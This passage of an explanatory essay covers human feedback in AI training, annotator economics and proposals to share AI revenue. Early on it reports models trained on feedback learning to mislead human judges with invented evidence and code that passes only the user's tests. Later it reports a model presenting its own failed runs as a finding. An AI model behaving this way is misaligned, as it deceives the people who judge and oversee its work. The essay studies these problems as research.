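| Reading, reward learned from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

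Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of standard training, but a later examination of their code casts doubt on that. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that the training program had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained seldom had a basis for answering correctly. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could score only how good an argument sounded.

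Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the reading task with Arena-style rewards, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. This time its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passage again but kept the newer model, it learned little, although its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, cuts affected about 30% of the problems, so they probably explain less of that result.

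Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. The team said that popular training software often truncates text, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. That situation is reasonable to study, but the original paper had called its methods standard and, according to the critics, mentioned neither the truncation nor the withheld passage.

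The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth. The human judges did have the passage, and the trained model still fooled them, so their error rates are evidence about people under time pressure. The replication suggests that a model learns to answer correctly when it has the information and correct answers are rewarded. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll themselves accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. How often this happens in commercial training depends on how often developers reward answers their judges cannot check, which becomes more likely as tasks get longer.

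### Helping people to judge

One response is to have AI help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which criticism written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise, so making both the critic and the model it criticises larger doesn't necessarily make the judge's job easier.

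Debate addresses the problem of invented flaws by giving the other side a chance to reply. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges significantly more accurate and changed far more of their beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The benefit also appeared to carry over to related topics. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

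When weaker AI models judged debates, the results ranged from significant improvements to declines. In panels of copies of the same model, wrong positions were at least as persuasive as right ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more favourable to debate, but it addresses the narrower question of whether debate helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers for training. For now, the case for debate is stronger when people judge than when models do.

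Another approach is to ask the judge an easier question. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) deals with answers that no evaluator can assess as a whole, so the judge decides only whether one specific claim about the answer holds up. For example, many lawyers who couldn't say whether a 200-page merger agreement is sound could still say whether clause 14 contradicts clause 6. A narrow question also makes a polished style less likely to influence the verdict. However, a person or model must first notice the possible contradiction.

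Skywork's results also support letting annotators use AI assistance, since its most valuable labels came from people who could consult chatbots. Data vendors, however, forbid annotators to use them. A vendor would have difficulty telling an annotator who checked a fact with a chatbot from one who pasted in its verdict.

### Whether chatbots make judges less independent

AI assistance can make a group of annotators less accurate even when it makes each of them more accurate. In the earlier example, each of three annotators was right 84% of the time, but their majority was right 93% of the time because they made their mistakes independently. If all three instead copy the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, each annotator improves by six percentage points, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90% because they all make the same mistakes.

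Real annotators wouldn't copy every answer, and an annotator who uses a chatbot to find evidence can stay largely independent of it. But similar effects could occur in people who never consult a chatbot at work. Someone who has read thousands of ChatGPT's replies may come to think that a good explanation looks like one of them. If that person then rates answers for ChatGPT's developer, the ratings will partly reflect ChatGPT's own style.

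In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people with opposite leanings made more similar decisions after talking to a chatbot. That could be a good sign, because learning the same relevant facts should bring people's judgements closer together. The consultancy result is more worrying. The judges became more confident but no more accurate, and someone who asks a single chatbot for its opinion is in much the same position.

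Neither experiment shows that regular chatbot use leaves people less able to judge for themselves, because both measured the effects of particular conversations rather than years of use. The evidence for a lasting loss of independence is weak, and the apparent carry-over from debate to related topics suggests that some kinds of assistance teach people something. A better test would randomly assign annotators to work with or without chatbots for several months, then have both groups judge the same difficult answers unaided.

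### A passing stage or a moving frontier

Some people expect human feedback to become unnecessary as models improve. A broader argument in Todd (2026), *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, supports this view. Todd argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that these tasks differ from mathematics and coding only in degree. Todd also argues that the usual training methods still work when results take longer to check, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

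The opposing view is that people will stop judging tasks that models have mastered and move on to harder ones, and to choosing what the models should aim for. The history of annotation fits this view so far. Vendors' workers went from labelling pictures of cats to comparing answers, then to writing rubrics and building fictional companies.

The growth in spending on experts seems to favour the second view. Rubrics and simulated workplaces score models automatically, but experts have to create them before a model can practise on them, so more automatic checking has meant more work for experts. Mercor took in more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when developers were already relying heavily on verifiable rewards. Its sales should have suffered if automatic checks simply replaced human judgement.

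That link may not last, because a developer can reuse a good rubric for years, whereas an annotator's comparison helps most with the current version of a model. Spending on experts could rise steeply while developers build up a stock of rubrics, then fall once they have enough. The linguist who could no longer find questions that a model would get wrong saw this happen in one field. Total spending kept growing because developers were buying work in other fields, and two years of growth can't show whether they will run out of new ones.

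AI can do a growing range of tasks. Success on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, according to The Decoder. Hong, Burnham and Bye dropped a basic charting task from their tests in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. In October the best models met 65% of the criteria on Epoch's tasks, and in November Hong found that the newer Fable 5.2 met 82%, though the two rounds may not have used identical tasks.

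These figures measure the models' work, which people still graded. The October tests show what a human grader can add. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Across the October tests, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement. This supports the moving-frontier view for now, but if Todd's trend continues, the frontier would move beyond most human graders within a few years.

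Better models won't settle disagreements about goals. OpenAI could not have used an automatic check to decide whether its InstructGPT contractors should put helpfulness or truthfulness first. Such a check also couldn't determine how much weight to give a minority that feels strongly, or whether a chatbot should aim to bring users back. A model could predict how people would answer these questions, but someone would still have to decide whose answers to follow.

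Decisions like these need far fewer people than labelling does. A small team can write a list of principles, and an AI judge can then apply it to millions of answers. Training could therefore still depend on human judgement long after developers have stopped employing tens of thousands of annotators, and most of that judgement would come from the developers' own staff.

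## Whether those who supply feedback are owed a share

A developer's own staff receive salaries and often shares in the company. Annotators receive a fee, and users get to use a chatbot. For more than a decade, some economists and technologists have argued that people who supply data should get more of what companies earn from it.

### Data as labour

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that people should be paid for their data. He complained that online services neither pay them nor charge them directly for what they receive. He later wrote *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) with the economist Glen Weyl and three others. They wrote that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's leisure that belongs to whoever collects it. If companies treated it as labour, they argued, it would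 belong to the people who produced it, and better contributions would earn more.

They objected to free data because the largest technology companies employ few people for their size, so an unusually small share of the companies' income seems to go to workers. They also objected that free data comes from whoever happens to use a product rather than from the people who know most about the subject. Vendors such as Mercor have since created much of the market that the paper found missing, but only for annotators.

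Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues also argued that a few large buyers hold down the price of data. They cited experiments that randomly varied pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and their own unfinished research on a Microsoft programme that gave people loyalty points for Bing searches. In both cases, supply changed proportionally much less than pay, so a buyer could cut its rate by 10% and lose far less than 10% of the supply.

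The Bing result also weakens their case. People search because they want to find something. If points hardly change how much they search, paying chatbot users may not produce much more data either. The argument for paying them would then have to rest on fairness instead of efficiency.

The comparison between giving feedback and labour is more convincing as a point about bargaining power than as a description of the activity, since few people would call a thumbs-down click work. Labour law exists largely because a company can usually do without one worker more easily than the worker can do without a wage, and a chatbot user has even less influence over the terms than a worker does. In *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl drew the practical conclusion by proposing a union for social media users.

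### Payment in kind

One argument against owing users a share is that free or cheap access already compensates them, and that access is a good deal. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* implies a loss of about $12 for each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, which investors have to cover.

But ChatGPT users don't strictly have to supply feedback in return for free access. They can turn off training and keep the free service, while ChatGPT Plus subscribers also supply data unless they change the setting. WildChat, by contrast, did give people free access in exchange for their chat logs. Lanier objects to such barter because everybody gets the same service however useful their data is, so nobody has a reason to contribute better data.

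### Eighty-three cents each

Developers can also reply that one person's feedback adds almost nothing. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data in 2026, which may include licensed text as well as human judgements. *Feeding the machine* cites a rough estimate, given by investors and insiders in 2025, that all AI developers together spend more than $10 billion a year on such data. TechSpot puts OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at $13.07 billion. The table divides these sums, and a hypothetical fund of $1 billion, equally among OpenAI's 1.2 billion users.

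| Sum to share out | Total | Per user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expected spending on training data, 2026 | $500 million | 42 cents |
| A hypothetical users' fund | $1 billion | 83 cents |
| All developers' spending on training data, 2025 | $10 billion | $8.33 |
| OpenAI's entire revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $10.89 |

So even if a developer paid its users as much as it might spend on experts, each would get less than a dollar a year. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) takes the much more generous position stated in its title. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to spend more on data in 2025 than the roughly $17 billion it paid Microsoft, mostly for computing. That sum would come to about $14 a user, but the people who wrote the text used in pretraining would have a strong claim to most of it.

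Equal shares also poorly reflect who contributes. If only one user in a thousand ever rated an answer, and the fund paid only those 1.2 million people, each would get $833. Many more people would then start rating answers, and the payment would fall.

If people were paid for each rating, some would rate badly. At a cent per rating, a program that clicked at random 10,000 times a day would earn $100. Developers could check for this, as data vendors do, but checking a rating can cost more than a cent. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, acknowledge the underlying problem in a footnote. A buyer who can't tell good information from bad will offer a price that suits the bad, and the people with good information will stop selling. They also think contributors take more care when they have a stake in the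 result. Both effects are plausible, and a stake in a common fund seems less likely to attract junk than a payment for each click.

### Why a small value can be part of a large one

The 83 cents is an average, and what one user adds at the margin is smaller still. The scaling rule that Aouad and colleagues found, under which the gain from M comparisons grows with √(log M), gives an idea of how much smaller. Suppose ten million users supply one comparison each, and the developer lets its model move far enough to benefit from them all. Removing one user's comparison reduces the gain by about three parts in a billion. Adding up ten million of these individual losses gives:

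1 / (2 × log 10,000,000) = 1 / 32.2 = 3.1%

But removing all ten million comparisons removes the entire gain. A developer could therefore pay each user exactly what their own comparison added and still keep about 97% of the value the users created together.

This complicates the proposal by Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues to base payments on the marginal value of each piece of data. They concede that more data on any fixed task eventually adds little, but argue that larger collections make harder tasks possible, so overall returns may decline only slowly. Developers' continued spending in new fields fits this argument, but that money pays for experts' work. For ordinary clicks, users would have to negotiate as a group to be paid more than a tiny amount.

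Users also have to refuse in very large numbers to hurt the developer, whereas a factory would close if a much smaller share of its workers left. Under the same rule, the developer would lose about 2% of the gain if half of the ten million users withdrew, 7% if 90% did, and 15% if 99% did.

But real users' judgements are less interchangeable than the simulated ones behind the rule. If every Welsh speaker opted out of training, there might be nobody left to show the developer that its model's Welsh was stilted. A boycott by a small group whose judgements are hard to replace could therefore have more influence than a much larger general boycott, though only if the developer cares enough about serving that group.

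In some ways a data strike is easier than an ordinary one, because a ChatGPT user can turn off training and lose nothing, whereas a striking worker loses wages. But data strikers would also have to stop rating answers, because OpenAI may train on a rated conversation even if the user has turned training off. And they can't take back what earlier models have learned from them, so the company could wait a long time.

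Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues imagined a union that could enforce a strike by controlling access to a platform, with friends on a social network discouraging one another from breaking it. But people mostly use chatbots alone, so nobody would notice if someone broke a strike.

### Experts who are paid once

Experts have more bargaining power, because there are fewer of them and developers already pay them. They complain that their pay stops when the task ends, even if developers keep using the resulting rubric for years. An expert who doesn't know whose model the rubric will train has little idea what the rubric is worth. A royalty would let both sides settle part of the price later, once they know how useful the rubric has been.

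Tracing a chatbot's earnings back to one rubric would be nearly impossible, but developers should know which rubrics they used in each training run. They could pay a rubric's writer each time they use it, much as broadcasters pay actors for repeats. An expert who spends ten hours on a rubric at $50 an hour earns $500. If the vendor instead paid $400 at once and $10 for every later run that used the rubric, the expert would break even after ten later runs. A rubric that the next model made obsolete would not be used that often, and an expert with rent due this month might sensibly prefer the $500.

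Shares in the vendor would spread that risk over many people's work. At Mercor's valuation of $20 billion, 1% of the company is worth $200 million, or about $6,700 for each of the 30,000 people who work on its platform in a week. That is thousands of times the hypothetical payment to a ChatGPT user. But far more than 30,000 people have probably worked for Mercor, which would reduce each person's portion, and the stock could collapse, as Appen's did.

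The case against royalties is that the fee already accounts for any harm the work may do to a contributor's career. A lawyer who expects such harm from writing rubrics can ask for more money or refuse the work, and the very high rates on some projects may include compensation for that risk.

That argument works for the time and effort the lawyer gives up but not for the damage to her profession. Suppose a vendor pays 1,000 lawyers a one-time fee of $20,000 each, or $20 million in total, to train a model. The model then reduces the income of all 400,000 lawyers in the country by $1,000 a year, or $400 million in total. A lawyer who turns the work down still loses the $1,000 a year, because the vendor will find someone else. She is better off accepting any fee that covers her time, so the vendor doesn't have to compensate her for the loss.

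A royalty wouldn't solve this either, because it would go to the 1,000 who did the work, not to the other 399,000. Clients would gain from cheaper legal advice, so the profession's loss isn't a loss to society as a whole. Royalties make sense as payment for reuse, but compensating people for falling wages would take something broader, such as a tax.

It is much harder to establish whether training work has lowered wages in the experts' own fields, because most of the evidence is about the training jobs themselves. According to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. Within about a week, the model no longer needed her corrections. She later left the industry for a job in sales. Her experience shows how quickly one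 kind of correction can lose its value, but it doesn't show whether speech and language pathologists are paid less as a result.

Foody, Mercor's chief executive, is more optimistic about experts' prospects, writing that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Yet the publication Human Resources Director quotes him describing Mercor's purchase of Deeptune as a way to overcome the obstacle to a leading developer "automating everything that people do". Demand for experts may well grow until that automation arrives, but a lawyer deciding whether to sell her knowledge has to consider what happens afterwards.

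A proper test would compare professions that sold vendors a lot of expertise with professions that were equally exposed to AI but sold little. Without that comparison, a fall in lawyers' fees could just as easily result from models learning from published judgments and textbooks as from annotators' work.

### Who would pay and who would decide

Some proposals would pay the people who give feedback, while others would pay the public or give people influence instead of money.

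| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would decide | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative or union | Developers, through a negotiated fee | Members' representatives | Start-ups, and union agreements in film and journalism |
| Collective withdrawal of data | Nobody, but developers would lose data | Users, through their settings | Individual opt-outs |
| Levy on model revenue | Companies selling access to models in the EU | The EU and organisations that collect royalties | A discussion paper |
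| Public ownership of half of each large AI company | Existing shareholders | A seven-member commission | A US Senate bill |
| Public feedback datasets | Sponsors and volunteers | The researchers who build them | WildChat, PRISM and Community Alignment |
| A say in how models behave | Developers | Users, or a panel of them | Surveys and a choice of personalities |

Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero unless its producers can restrict access to it. For this reason, Vincent and colleagues want trusted organisations to negotiate for large groups of people, including over the records that chatbot users leave. These organisations would bargain over permitted uses and reporting as well as money. A person whose chats OpenAI already holds can withhold only future chats from it.

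The users could instead try to sell their old chats to a rival developer, but those chats include the model's answers, which OpenAI's terms forbid using to build a competitor. A cooperative would have a much better claim to its members' own questions, corrections and ratings.

Competition law is another obstacle, because independent sellers who agree on a price may be breaking it. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments to state clearly that groups like these are allowed, or to create an exemption. This matters especially to annotators, because contractors in the United States generally lack an employee's right to bargain collectively.

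Skilled workers with established unions have already won some protection. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, under which studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and can't require writers to use AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. These agreements cover work for studios, not the training of chatbots. The unions could stop film production by going on strike, whereas a vendor can replace a striking annotator from a long list of applicants.

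*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tools for tracing a model's behaviour back to particular data would give people something to bargain with, but that even publishers have little power if developers can do without a licence. It predicts that collective action over data will be as hard to organise as the movement for labour rights, which took decades.

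A levy would not require contributors to organise. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies selling access to AI models in the EU pay a percentage of that revenue into a common fund. In return, they could train on publicly available content even if its owners object. Most of the fund would go to creators and other rights holders, and a fixed share to libraries, archives, public broadcasters and similar bodies. The percentage is undecided. Chatbot users and annotators would get nothing for their feedback, because the scheme pays for public content and their work isn't public. A similar levy could include them, but it would need either records of who contributed what or a decision to spend the money on something that benefits them all.

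The most ambitious proposal would pay people whether or not they had contributed. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a sovereign wealth fund. Quartz (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual AI revenue. According to Sanders's office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), the fund could begin by paying out 5% of its value a year, or more than $1,000 for every American. A commission would use the fund's votes to block company decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the commission's members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

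The payment is so much larger than 83 cents because it comes from the companies' entire value rather than a data budget. Paying it to about 340 million Americans would cost $350 billion a year, about 27 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Companies that lose money can't pay dividends on that scale, so the fund would have to sell shares every year and would depend on buyers still paying today's prices.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders bases the public's claim to a share on creative work that companies used "without permission, without acknowledgment, without compensation". That description fits the books and articles used in pretraining better than feedback from annotators, who consented and received a fee. The fund would pay nothing to an annotator in Nairobi but the full amount to an American who had never used a chatbot. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor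 Y Combinator, called the bill a war on building start-ups, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*.

Milder versions of public ownership have support beyond the American left. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump planned to discuss public shareholdings with AI companies, though no legal mechanism for them existed. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about a stake that would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation, equivalent to a single payment of about $125 per American. A government that owned part of OpenAI would also profit from regulating it leniently.

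Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, consider a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. The British MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Nearly seven in ten Americans support some compulsory transfer from AI companies, according to Diamant's *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026).

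Public feedback datasets share the data itself. Skywork built its reward models largely from public preference pairs, though it had to pay people to check some of them. A public dataset helps a small developer more than a large one, which could afford its own. But both can use it, and the contributors usually have no claim on what either earns. The data also becomes outdated as models change, so somebody has to keep paying for new rounds of feedback.

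Influence over how a model behaves may be worth more to users than any of the small payments, since 83 cents makes little difference to anyone and a decision about how much weight to give to hearts affects every conversation. Meta could have shown a panel of users the three versions of its chatbot, along with the figures on helpfulness and safety, and asked them which to release.

The choice of panel would matter, as the PRISM study's simulations showed. A vote open to everyone would probably attract enthusiasts, as Arena does. Users might also vote for the flattery that developers have promised to reduce, since most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison preferred the sycophantic chatbot. A panel that had heard the evidence on how flattery affects people might choose differently.
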